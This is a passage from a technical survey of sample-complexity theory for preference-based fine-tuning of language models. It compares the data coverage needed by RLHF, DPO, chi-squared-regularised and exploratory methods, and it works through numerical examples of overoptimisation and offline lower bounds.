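| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | Plug-in, all-policy coverage | $D^2\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | $\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | Numerical rewards and comparisons |
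| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Plug-in, reference-policy coverage | $e^{2/\beta}C\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | None | Comparisons |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | Pessimism, single-policy coverage | $D^2_{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | $C^{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | Numerical rewards, extended to comparisons |
| Ji and colleagues | Pessimism, unrelated rewards | $SAC^{\pi^*}/(\beta n)$ | Same | Numerical rewards |
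| *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* | Pessimism, forward KL | $C^{\pi^*}D^2_{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta n)$ | $SA/(\beta n)$ for unrelated rewards | Numerical rewards |
| Hao and colleagues | Pessimism, $H$ decisions | $H^7SAC^{\pi^*}/(\beta n)$ | None | Numerical rewards |
| Liu, offline data | Pessimism, $\beta\ge1.4H$ | $H^3SAC^{\pi^*}/(\beta n)$ | Same | Numerical rewards |

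### Converting back to ordinary regret

Because of the penalty, regret in true reward can exceed the regularised regret by at most $\beta K$, where $K=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$. As the opening section showed, balancing this term against the regularised regret brings back a $1/\sqrt n$ rate. If the applicable coverage coefficient $C$ is fixed, the two balance at $\beta=\sqrt{C\log N_{\mathcal R}/(Kn)}$, and the bound is $2\sqrt{CK\log N_{\mathcal R}/n}$.

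But $C$ depends on $\beta$, because with a smaller $\beta$ the optimal policy can concentrate on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Suppose one response has reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the reference policy produces the reward-1 response once in a thousand tries. The last column below uses $C^{\pi^*}\log N_{\mathcal R}/(\beta\varepsilon)$ with $\log N_{\mathcal R}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants.

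| $\beta$ | Ordinary regret of the regularised optimum | $C^{\pi^*}$ | Samples for regularised regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 2.7 | None, since the reference policy already qualifies |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 129 | 650,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 957 | 9.6 million |
| 0.05 | below 0.00001 | 1,000 | 20 million |

The coverage coefficient is small only at temperatures where the target policy is hardly better than the reference. When the target has low ordinary regret, $C^{\pi^*}$ is close to its limit of 1,000, the coefficient for the unpenalised best policy. Using that limit for $C$ at every temperature makes the conversion valid and gives the single-policy rate that pessimism achieves without a penalty, multiplied by $\sqrt K$, which is about 2.6 here.

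The greedy-sampling bound converts to a much weaker bound on unregularized regret. Its factor $e^{2/\beta}$ must stay below $n$, so $\beta$ cannot fall below about $2/\log n$, and the term $\beta K$ shrinks only like $2K/\log n$. With $K=6.9$ and a million comparisons, that term is about 1, the largest possible regret.

Liu reaches the same conclusion about the rate for tasks with several decisions. With a uniform reference policy over $A$ actions, the regularised optimum falls short of the unregularised one by at most $\beta H\log A$. Reducing that shortfall to $\varepsilon$ requires a temperature below $\varepsilon$, and at such temperatures the number of samples needed grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. The $1/n$ rate therefore helps a developer who wants the penalised policy itself, for instance to keep answers varied, but not one who uses the penalty only as a safeguard.

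### How much true reward a KL budget can buy

A KL penalty alone does not rule out overoptimisation, in which true reward falls while training keeps raising the fitted reward. Developers therefore often limit how far the policy may move from the reference. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how that limit should depend on the number of comparisons.

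In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each prompt makes a random share $p$ of all responses suitable. A policy learns from $n$ labelled pairs and may move a KL distance of at most $K_{\max}$ from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its expected true reward then exceeds the reference policy's by at most

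$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K_{\max},\,\log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

One quantity in the minimum comes from the KL distance and the other from the number of comparisons. The reward of a response drawn from the reference policy has normal tails, so moving a KL distance $K_{\max}$ from that policy can raise the mean reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K_{\max}}$. The $n$ comparisons involve at most $2n$ responses, of which about $2pn$ suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pn$. The best of $m$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$.

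Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets that come within a constant factor of this bound. They take about $\sqrt{2n}$ responses and compare every pair once. The result holds for both error-free and Bradley–Terry labels, but with Bradley–Terry labels the constant depends on the noise.

With $p=0.01$, the limit set by the data is $3.3\sigma$ for 10,000 comparisons, $3.9\sigma$ for 100,000 and $4.5\sigma$ for a million. The corresponding KL budgets are about 5.3, 7.6 and 9.9. With a smaller budget, the policy misses reward that the data would let it gain, while increasing the budget beyond these values only means the policy can exploit errors in the fitted reward more.

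To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the larger model. A curve proportional to $\sqrt{\log n}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in true reward and fitted better than curves proportional to $n$ or $\sqrt n$. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve, although human labels may behave differently from a model's.

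The formula suggests a much smaller change in temperature than the regret bounds do. For normally distributed rewards, the optimum at temperature $\beta$ has a KL distance of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the reference policy. Matching that distance to the budget gives $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\log(1+2pn)}$. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million then lowers $\beta$ from $0.31\sigma$ to $0.22\sigma$, whereas the regret conversion with a fixed $C$ lowers it by a factor of ten.

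The two recommendations differ because they rest on different assumptions about generalisation. The regret bounds assume that the reward belongs to a class of fixed size, so enough comparisons determine it on every response the data cover. In Aouad and colleagues' model, labels on some responses give no information about the rest, so more data mainly add new candidates to choose from.

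## What data DPO needs, and what no offline method can avoid

DPO's loss is derived from the KL-penalised problem, but training never computes the KL divergence. It evaluates the policy only on responses in the dataset. A policy can therefore minimise the loss and still give most of its probability to responses that no rater compared.

### What the loss leaves free

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy produces $y_1$ and $y_2$ about half the time each, and $y_3$ once in a million samples. The true reward is 1 for $y_1$ and 0 for the other two, and $\beta=1$. A few thousand comparisons drawn from the reference policy will almost certainly not include $y_3$.

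With enough labels on $y_1$ and $y_2$, the DPO loss determines only the ratio of their probabilities, which should be $e^{1/\beta}\approx2.7$. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and one in a million minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them probabilities of 0.0073, 0.0027 and 0.99. The second policy has a KL divergence of 13.6 from the reference and a regularised regret of about 14, on a task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its implicit reward for $y_3$ is about 18 higher than for $y_1$.

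The loss does contain a kind of regulariser. Let $z$ be the log-probability ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred response minus that of the other response. For small $z$,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta z)\approx\log2-\frac{\beta z}{2}+\frac{\beta^2z^2}{8}.$$

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) expands a broad family of direct losses to obtain a linear term, which rewards favouring the preferred response, and a quadratic term, which penalizes any departure from the reference policy. The quadratic term is an average over the responses in the data, whereas the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses. In an example with mixtures of Gaussians, the quadratic term has local minima that the KL divergence does not share, so reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other.

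Training does not necessarily find the bad policy. If every response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent on the DPO loss would never change the score of $y_3$, because that score cancels from the difference $z$. In a language model, however, all responses share parameters, so an update that changes the scores of $y_1$ and $y_2$ can also raise or lower the score of $y_3$, and the loss has no term to correct this.

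### The coverage each route needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this observation into a formal separation between DPO and two-stage RLHF. They assume that DPO's implicit reward matches the true reward, including its absolute level, up to a mean squared error of $\epsilon$ under the reference policy. This is a stronger condition than comparisons can guarantee. They show that if the reference policy never gives some response, a policy can still satisfy this condition and have a penalised objective of $-\infty$.

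The construction lowers the implicit reward of every covered response by $\sqrt\epsilon$. This keeps the error at $\epsilon$ but multiplies the probability of each covered response by $e^{-\sqrt\epsilon/\beta}$, and the lost probability goes to the uncovered response. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, 63% of the probability on covered responses moves this way. The KL divergence is infinite if the policy puts any probability on a response that the reference policy never gives. Song and colleagues prove the same result for IPO (identity preference optimization), a direct method with a squared loss.

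A language model gives every text some positive probability, so the coverage coefficient is not infinite in practice, but its size still matters. For DPO, Song and colleagues bound the regularised regret by a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt\epsilon$, where $C_{\text{glo}}$ is the coverage coefficient taken over all possible policies. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is therefore the reciprocal of the smallest probability that the reference model gives any response, so it is at least as large as the number of possible responses. For 100-token answers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least about $10^{470}$.

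For two-stage RLHF the coefficient only has to cover policies within a KL distance of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, where $R'$ is the largest absolute value that the fitted reward can take. The learned policy always lies in this range, because the closed form gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]}{\beta}-\mathbb E_x[\log Z(x)]\le\frac{\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta}\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

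A limit on KL distance rules out very little when responses are long, as the previous section noted for a similar condition, so this coefficient can also be extremely large. The separation still holds because fitted rewards between 0 and 1 impose a stronger limit, capping probability ratios at $e^{1/\beta}$. With that cap, the three-term split bounds regularised regret by $2e^{1/(2\beta)}\sqrt\epsilon$. The factor in front of $\sqrt\epsilon$ is 3.3 at $\beta=1$ and about 300 at $\beta=0.1$. The second value is still large for a small dataset, but the factor does not grow with the number of possible responses.

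### New responses without new labels

Two-stage RLHF gets this protection by generating text, using the same human labels as DPO. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of every response the policy produces. In the three-response example, once the policy produces $y_3$ most of the time, each $y_3$ sample incurs a penalty of nearly 14, which no reward between 0 and 1 can offset. The penalty applies even though no one has learned whether $y_3$ is a good response.

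The reward model must also be bounded. If it could assign $y_3$ a reward of 100, two-stage RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO. Song and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a log-probability ratio of a large network, and there is no equally natural way to bound it on every response. If the policy class contained only policies $\pi_r$ with bounded $r$, DPO would have the same guarantee as two-stage RLHF.

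Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for the plug-in form of two-stage RLHF. Liu's example in the previous section, which uses numerical rewards, supports this at low temperatures.

Their remedy for DPO is hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds the missing penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

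Each training step draws a batch of comparisons for the first term, then generates responses from the current policy to estimate the second. Generating these responses takes computing time but requires no labels or reward model.

In the example, the two policies with equal DPO loss differ by 13.5 in KL divergence, so even a small $\lambda$ is enough to favour the one with lower divergence and return the probability of $y_3$ to about one in a million. The penalty also pulls $y_1$ and $y_2$ slightly towards equal probability, which is a reason to keep $\lambda$ small.

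The HyPO theorem covers a version with a hard limit, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})\le2R'/\beta$, and gives it the same form of guarantee as two-stage RLHF. In practice $R'$ is unknown and $\lambda$ is a tuning parameter. HyPO beat DPO in the paper's summarisation tests but scored below published PPO results, which suggests that the missing penalty explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

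### When probability should leave the data

Moving probability to unseen responses can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Raters compare only the first two. If the true reward weights are $(1,10)$, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The printed proof has the weights in the other order, which would make the best response one that raters had seen.) The third response lies on the same line in feature space as the other two, so comparisons of those two also determine its reward. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy assigns the unseen response a probability of 98.9%, and the probabilities of both compared responses fall from 33% to about 1% or less.

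During DPO training, the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses often both fall. The model may be generalising correctly, or probability may be shifting to arbitrary text, and the training loss does not distinguish the two.

### Why the squared loss can do better than the logistic loss

Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, analyse direct methods as plain loss minimisation, without the inversion that led to DPO. Every method in their framework applies some loss to the log-ratio difference $z$. DPO uses the logistic loss, and IPO uses

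$$\Big(z-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Their yardstick is the policy $\pi^\star$ that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once. For DPO with Bradley–Terry raters, this is the regularised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. Let $\epsilon_n$ be the amount by which the learned policy's expected loss exceeds the minimum, and let $M$ bound the log-ratio differences. Then

$$\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\Vert\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_n}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\epsilon_n}{c}}+\frac{e^M}{2}\cdot\frac{C\epsilon_n}{c}.$$

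The constant $c$ measures how sharply the expected loss curves upward around $\pi^\star$, so it determines how far a policy with small excess loss can be from $\pi^\star$. The coefficient $C$ is the largest factor by which a squared error in the log-ratios can grow when averaged over $\pi^\star$'s responses instead of the data. It plays the role of single-policy coverage.

An assumption about $M$ reconciles this result with Song and colleagues' finding that DPO needs far more than single-policy coverage. Agarwal and colleagues assume that no log-probability exceeds $M/4$ in absolute value, for any policy in the class or for the reference. This limits how far probability can move to unseen responses, but the bound grows with $e^M$. If the reference policy gives a response once in a million tries, $M$ is at least 55 and $e^M$ is at least $10^{24}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical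 guarantee for language models, but it does show how curvature and coverage interact.

The KL bound also shrinks slowly as $n$ grows. Agarwal and colleagues take $\epsilon_n$ to be typically of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes the bound shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. If the loss is sufficiently curved, one can often prove that $\epsilon_n$ is of order $d_P/n$, and then halving the bound takes four times as many.

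The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the logistic loss has curvature $1/\kappa(\beta z)$, which falls exponentially as $z$ grows. Here $\kappa$ is the same factor that made large reward gaps hard to estimate. With one label per pair, the logistic loss keeps decreasing as $z$ grows, for every $\beta$, so DPO training tends to increase $z$. The squared loss has its minimum at $z=1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 at $\beta=0.1$, and its gradient pushes $z$ back down if it overshoots. In Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the average log-ratio difference reached about 73 under DPO and stayed below 5 under IPO.

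This matters most when there are few comparisons and training repeats each pair many times. Early stopping limits the same growth, and Agarwal and colleagues treat it as one way to restrict the policy class.

The argument for IPO assumes that the policy $\pi^\star$ exists, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge is a weak point. For the squared loss, this requires preference probabilities that are linear in the reward gap, and under the Bradley–Terry model they are not. Suppose three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0. Minimizing the squared loss pushes $z$ towards a multiple of the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which is 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 0.96 for the two extremes. But log-ratio differences add, so fitting both neighbouring pairs would give the extremes 1.52 instead of 0.96, and no policy fits all three pairs. The policy IPO learns therefore depends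 on which pairs the raters saw. Agarwal and colleagues extend their theorem to approximate fits, but one must still choose between a better-behaved loss and a more plausible model of raters.

### Responses the reference policy almost never gives

The failures so far belong to particular methods. Others come from the data and affect two-stage RLHF, DPO and pessimistic methods alike.

The simplest limit on offline methods is that a good response may never appear in the data. If the reference policy gives it with probability $p$, it is absent from $n$ comparisons sampled from that policy with probability $(1-p)^{2n}\approx e^{-2pn}$. For $p=1/10{,}000$ and 1,000 comparisons, that is 82%. Suppose every other response has reward ½, and this one has reward 1 in one possible world and 0 in another. If the response is absent from the data and shares no features with the others, the labels have the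 same distribution in both worlds. A policy that gives the response with probability $q$ has regret $(1-q)/2$ in the first world and $q/2$ in the second, which averages ¼. Since the response is absent 82% of the time, any offline method has an expected regret of at least $0.82 \times ¼ > 0.2$ in at least one of the worlds.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves a version of this for regularised regret. For every $\beta$ below about 0.087 there is a two-response problem on which DPO has regularised regret of at least 1/8, with constant probability, until the number of comparisons exceeds

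$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}.$$

At $\beta=0.05$ this is 6 comparisons, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. The number grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls because the reference policy has to produce the rare responses favoured at low temperatures before anyone can label them.

The same proposition also applies to online DPO, which draws each new pair from the latest policy and has raters label it. If the policy never produces the good response, new labels do not help. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a lower bound of about $\min\{C^{\pi^*},e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ on the number of labels needed, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward.

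Deliberate exploration avoids the need for extra labels when coverage is poor. XPO, the algorithm in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, adds a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference policy. This moves probability to responses that nobody has compared, which harms offline DPO but is useful in XPO because raters then label the responses the model generates. According to Foster and colleagues, XPO needs on the order of $d^2\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ labels for a linear class of dimension $d$, however poor the coverage. They also prove that poor coverage still increases computation, since within their framework every algorithm must draw at least about $\min\{C^{\pi^*},e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$ samples from the model. This tradeoff is usually good for a developer whose scarce resource is human labels, but it requires raters who are available during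 training.

### A lower bound in n, dimension and coverage

The arguments about missing responses do not show how fast an offline method can improve once the data contain the important responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) answers this question with a minimax lower bound, a limit on how well any method can do on its worst problem.

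They consider policies $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\theta^\top\phi}$, where for linear rewards $\theta=\omega/\beta$. The target $\theta^*$ lies within a distance $L$ of the reference policy's parameters. Their coverage coefficient $C_{\text{loc}}$ compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under a policy up to $L$ away, in the worst direction. For $n$ comparisons drawn from the reference policy, every method has, on some problem and up to constants,

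$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_1\ge d\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{loc}}}{n}},\qquad \mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\beta\Vert\hat\pi)\ge\min\Big\{\frac{C_{\text{loc}}}{n},\frac1{d^2}\Big\}.$$

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in regularised regret, but the two nearly agree when the policies are close.

The hard problems have one prompt and $d$ responses with unrelated rewards. The target is close to uniform, while the reference policy nearly always gives the same response. With ten responses and $L=8$, that response makes up 99.7% of the reference policy's output and the other nine about 0.03% each. At $\beta=0.1$, the target is uniform if each of the nine has a reward 0.8 higher than the common response. Among 1,000 comparisons, about six involve any of the nine, and in the rest raters compare the common response with itself. Here $C_{\text{loc}}$ is about $e^8\approx3{,}000$,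 and $n$ comparisons are worth roughly $n/C_{\text{loc}}$ well-chosen ones.

The parameter error contains a factor of the dimension $d$ because each of the nine rare responses has to be learned separately. The first term of the KL bound does not depend on $d$, which Kim and colleagues argue is correct for targets close to uniform. With distances other than the sum of absolute errors, their worst case has only one poorly covered response, and the bound depends less strongly on $d$.

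The $1/n$ limit, like the fast rates in the previous section, applies to approximating the penalised optimum. Criteria that depend only on the top-ranked response can behave differently, as Kang's exponential rate showed. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), which studies models that adapt to individual users, finds that for such a criterion the number of comparisons logged from the reference policy need only grow like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

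### What labelling fresh responses changes

Kim and colleagues compare this limit with on-policy DPO, which repeatedly draws a batch of pairs from the current policy, collects raters' labels for them, and refits the policy with the ordinary DPO loss. It uses no exploration bonus. In the ten-response example, the first large batch contains enough of the nine rare responses to move the policy towards uniform. The second batch contains those responses far more often, so its labels are more informative, and the third policy improves further.

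To reach a parameter error of $\varepsilon$ with bounded rewards, the total numbers of comparisons are, up to constants, logarithms and factors of $d$,

$$n_{\text{offline}}\ge\frac{C_{\text{loc}}}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{on-policy}}\approx\max\Big\{\frac{L^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C_{\text{loc}}\log\frac L\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons an offline method needs to reach a given accuracy. For the on-policy method, it mostly increases the size of the first batch, which has to be of order $C_{\text{loc}}$. After that, reaching a given accuracy takes about as many comparisons as it would with good data. With $C_{\text{loc}}=3{,}000$, $L=8$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formulas give 300,000 comparisons offline and about 13,000 on-policy. These figures only illustrate the scaling, since with the theorem's constants a single batch in this example would require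 billions of comparisons.

If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the target, the batches can differ in size. Kim and colleagues show that it is possible to start with a large batch, shrink the following ones geometrically, and finish with another large batch for precision. The total size is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

Unlike two-stage RLHF's advantage over DPO, the gain here comes from new labels, given by human raters or by another model that stands in for them. Two-stage RLHF and HyPO generate new responses but collect no new labels for them, so the offline lower bound still applies to both.

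The lower bound assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, but a developer who has not yet collected labels can choose other responses to compare. Kim and colleagues also analyse a two-round scheme in which half of each batch comes from a fixed distribution, designed so that no response's predicted reward is too uncertain. This scheme needs on the order of $dL^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, with no coverage coefficient, when error is measured in the feature directions that matter to the target policy. Raters can label the designed half before training begins. However, to find the design, the developer must solve an optimisation problem over all possible responses for every prompt, which is feasible for a short list of candidate answers but not for free text.

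## Direct methods that build in pessimism

An offline method cannot find a good response that the data leave out, but it should at least match any policy whose responses the data cover well. FREEHAND and SPAC guarantee this, although FREEHAND has to search a confidence set and SPAC has to generate new text at every step. The methods in this section get a similar guarantee by changing the DPO loss or by combining several policies trained with it.

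### An example in which no temperature works

DPO can perform worse than a well-covered policy even when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, using an example with one prompt, four responses and a two-member reward class.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Rival reward in the class |
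|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1/2$ | ½ | ½ |
| B | $1/(2n)$ | 1 | 0 |
| C | $1/(2n)$ | 0 | 1 |
| D | $(n-2)/(2n)$ | 0 | 0 |

For large $n$, there is about a 13% chance that the $n$ comparisons contain neither B nor C. Both rewards then fit the labels equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one. No method can learn from these data that B is best, but A makes up half of the responses, so a method should be able to match the policy that always gives A.

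With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised optimum for the wrong reward gives C 96% of the time and A 4%. This policy earns about 0.02, whereas always giving A earns 0.5. A's probability falls from 50% to 4% although raters tend to prefer it to D, so DPO also lowers the probability of preferred responses here for no good reason.

A larger temperature helps in this example. At $\beta=1/\log n$, about 0.14, the same mistake costs only 0.03. To rule out large temperatures as well, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt with the same reference probabilities, on which A is better than everything else by

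$$\zeta=\frac{\log2}{2\log n}.$$

If $\beta\ge1/(2\log n)$, the KL-penalised optimum gives A at most two thirds of the time on this prompt, even when the fitted reward is exactly right. Across both prompts, with probability at least 6%, DPO's regret against always giving A is at least $1/16$ when $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$ and at least $\log2/(16\log n)$ when $\beta$ is larger.

The bound for larger temperatures is only 0.006 at $n=1{,}000$, but it matters because halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons. For a small dataset, the constant loss at low temperatures is more worrying. Liu's earlier example of that loss needed nearly as many separate rewards as samples, but this one needs only two candidate rewards. Two-stage RLHF with a KL penalty fails in the same way because it returns the same policies as DPO in this example.

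### The χPO loss

Huang and colleagues' remedy, χ²-preference optimization (χPO), changes one function in the DPO loss. Write $q_i^w$ for the probability ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the preferred response in comparison $i$, and $q_i^l$ for that of the other response. The two losses are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(\beta\log q_i^w-\beta\log q_i^l\big),$$

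$$\mathcal L_{\chi\text{PO}}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\Big(\mathrm{clip}\big[\beta\phi(q_i^w)-\beta\phi(q_i^l)\big]\Big),\qquad\phi(q)=q+\log q.$$

Rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the clip limits the difference to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$.

The function $\phi$ comes from a different penalty. Suppose the objective subtracts $\beta$ times the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the reference policy, for some convex $f$. At an optimum that gives every response positive probability, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot help, so

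$$r(x,y)=\beta f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+Z(x)$$

for some $Z(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels when one compares two responses. The KL penalty has $f(q)=q\log q$ and $f'(q)=\log q+1$. The χ² penalty has $f(q)=\tfrac12(q-1)^2$ and $f'(q)=q-1$. Adding the two penalties gives exactly $f'(q)=q+\log q$.

With a χ² penalty alone, the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then fails. The KL part keeps every probability positive. Its weight relative to the χ² part can be any positive number up to 1 without changing the rate.

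The new penalty makes it much harder to move probability to rare responses. In every policy, some response has a ratio of at most 1, where $\phi$ is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most $R$, so at the optimum no $\phi(q)$ exceeds $1+R/\beta$, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le1+\frac R\beta,$$

whereas the KL optimum can reach $e^{R/\beta}$. At $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$ the caps are 21 and about 485 million. In the four-response example with the wrong reward and $n=1{,}000$, the χPO policy gives C about 0.5% of the time and A more than 99%. It has made the same mistake about the reward as DPO and loses less than 0.003.

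### Why the χ² penalty tracks uncertainty

The χ² divergence is, up to a constant, a coverage coefficient. Let

$$\bar C^{\pi}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the average of the ratio whose maximum is $C^\pi$, so it is never larger than $C^\pi$. Let $\epsilon^2$ be the mean square, under the reference policy, of the fitted reward's error, centred for each prompt as before. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument then bounds a policy's average reward error by $\sqrt{\bar C^\pi}\,\epsilon$. Subtracting the penalty, and ignoring a constant that is the same for all policies, leaves

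$$\sqrt{\bar C^{\pi}}\,\epsilon-\frac\beta2\,\bar C^{\pi}\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the policy. The penalty grows faster than the possible overestimate of the learned policy's reward, however far that policy moves from the data. This bounds the term in the three-part split that otherwise requires all-policy concentrability.

The KL divergence has no such relation to the reward error. An earlier section described a policy that gives one response 1% of the time, although the reference policy gives that response with probability $10^{-30}$. The policy's KL divergence is only 0.6, but its $\bar C^\pi$ is about $10^{26}$.

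Huang and colleagues extend this argument to a method with no separate reward model. They use the fact that any policy $\pi$ with positive probabilities maximises its own implicit reward, $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus the mixed penalty. Fitting the policy to the labels with $\phi$ therefore learns a reward and, at the same time, the policy that is optimal for it under that penalty.

χPO's penalty does not account for similarity between responses. If a linear reward class lets labels on common responses determine the reward of a rare one, Zhu and colleagues' feature-based penalty can use that information, but the χPO bound is as loose for the rare response as it would be without it.

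### The χPO bound

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- The true reward lies between 0 and $R$, with $R\ge1$.
- The policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimum under the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in $\Pi$, implicit rewards for the same prompt differ by at most $M$, where $M\ge R$.

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every comparison policy $\pi$ at once,

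$$V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le32\,Me^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{2\bar C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,\bar C^{\pi}+\frac{256\,M^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The middle term is the bias from penalising $\pi$ itself, and the last is what remains of overoptimisation. Choosing $\beta$ to balance them gives

$$\beta=16\,Me^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n\,\bar C^{\pi}}},\qquad V(\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\le78\,Me^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

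(Huang and colleagues give a constant of 68, which is too small for the three terms above.) This bound is on ordinary regret, unlike the fast rates for KL-penalised objectives.

With $R=1$, $M=2$, $\bar C^\pi=2$ and $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=10$, the theorem requires about 2.7 billion comparisons to guarantee a regret of 0.1. Without the constants and the factors in $R$ and $M$, 2,000 would suffice. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the regret bound scales with coverage and $n$, but it gives no useful guarantee to a developer with a few thousand comparisons.

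The limit $M$ caps every probability ratio in the class at about $M/\beta$. The mixed-penalty optimum satisfies a cap of this size anyway, so one can discard any policy that violates it. The cap resembles an all-policy concentrability assumption, but relying on it alone would give a worse result, with regret falling like $n^{-1/3}$ once $\beta$ is tuned. DPO cannot impose a cap of this size, because a class that contains the KL optimum must allow ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$.

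The approach works equally well in two stages. Huang and colleagues analyse a method that fits a reward model and then maximises the fitted reward minus a slightly smoothed χ² penalty, which keeps the penalty from growing without limit. Its regret is of order

$$Re^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\bar C^{\pi}\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}+R\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n_x}},$$

plus any error in the policy optimisation. Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $n_x$ is the number of unlabelled prompts. The limit $M$ disappears, since one can simply clip a reward model. More importantly for a developer who is short of labels, the comparisons only have to determine the reward. The size of the policy class affects how many prompts are needed, and prompts are cheap.

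These guarantees assume that raters' preferences follow a consistent reward function. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for any offline method when no reward function can explain the preferences.

### DPO plus a supervised loss

A simpler change is to keep the DPO loss and also train the policy to imitate some trusted responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularized preference optimization (RPO). Its loss is

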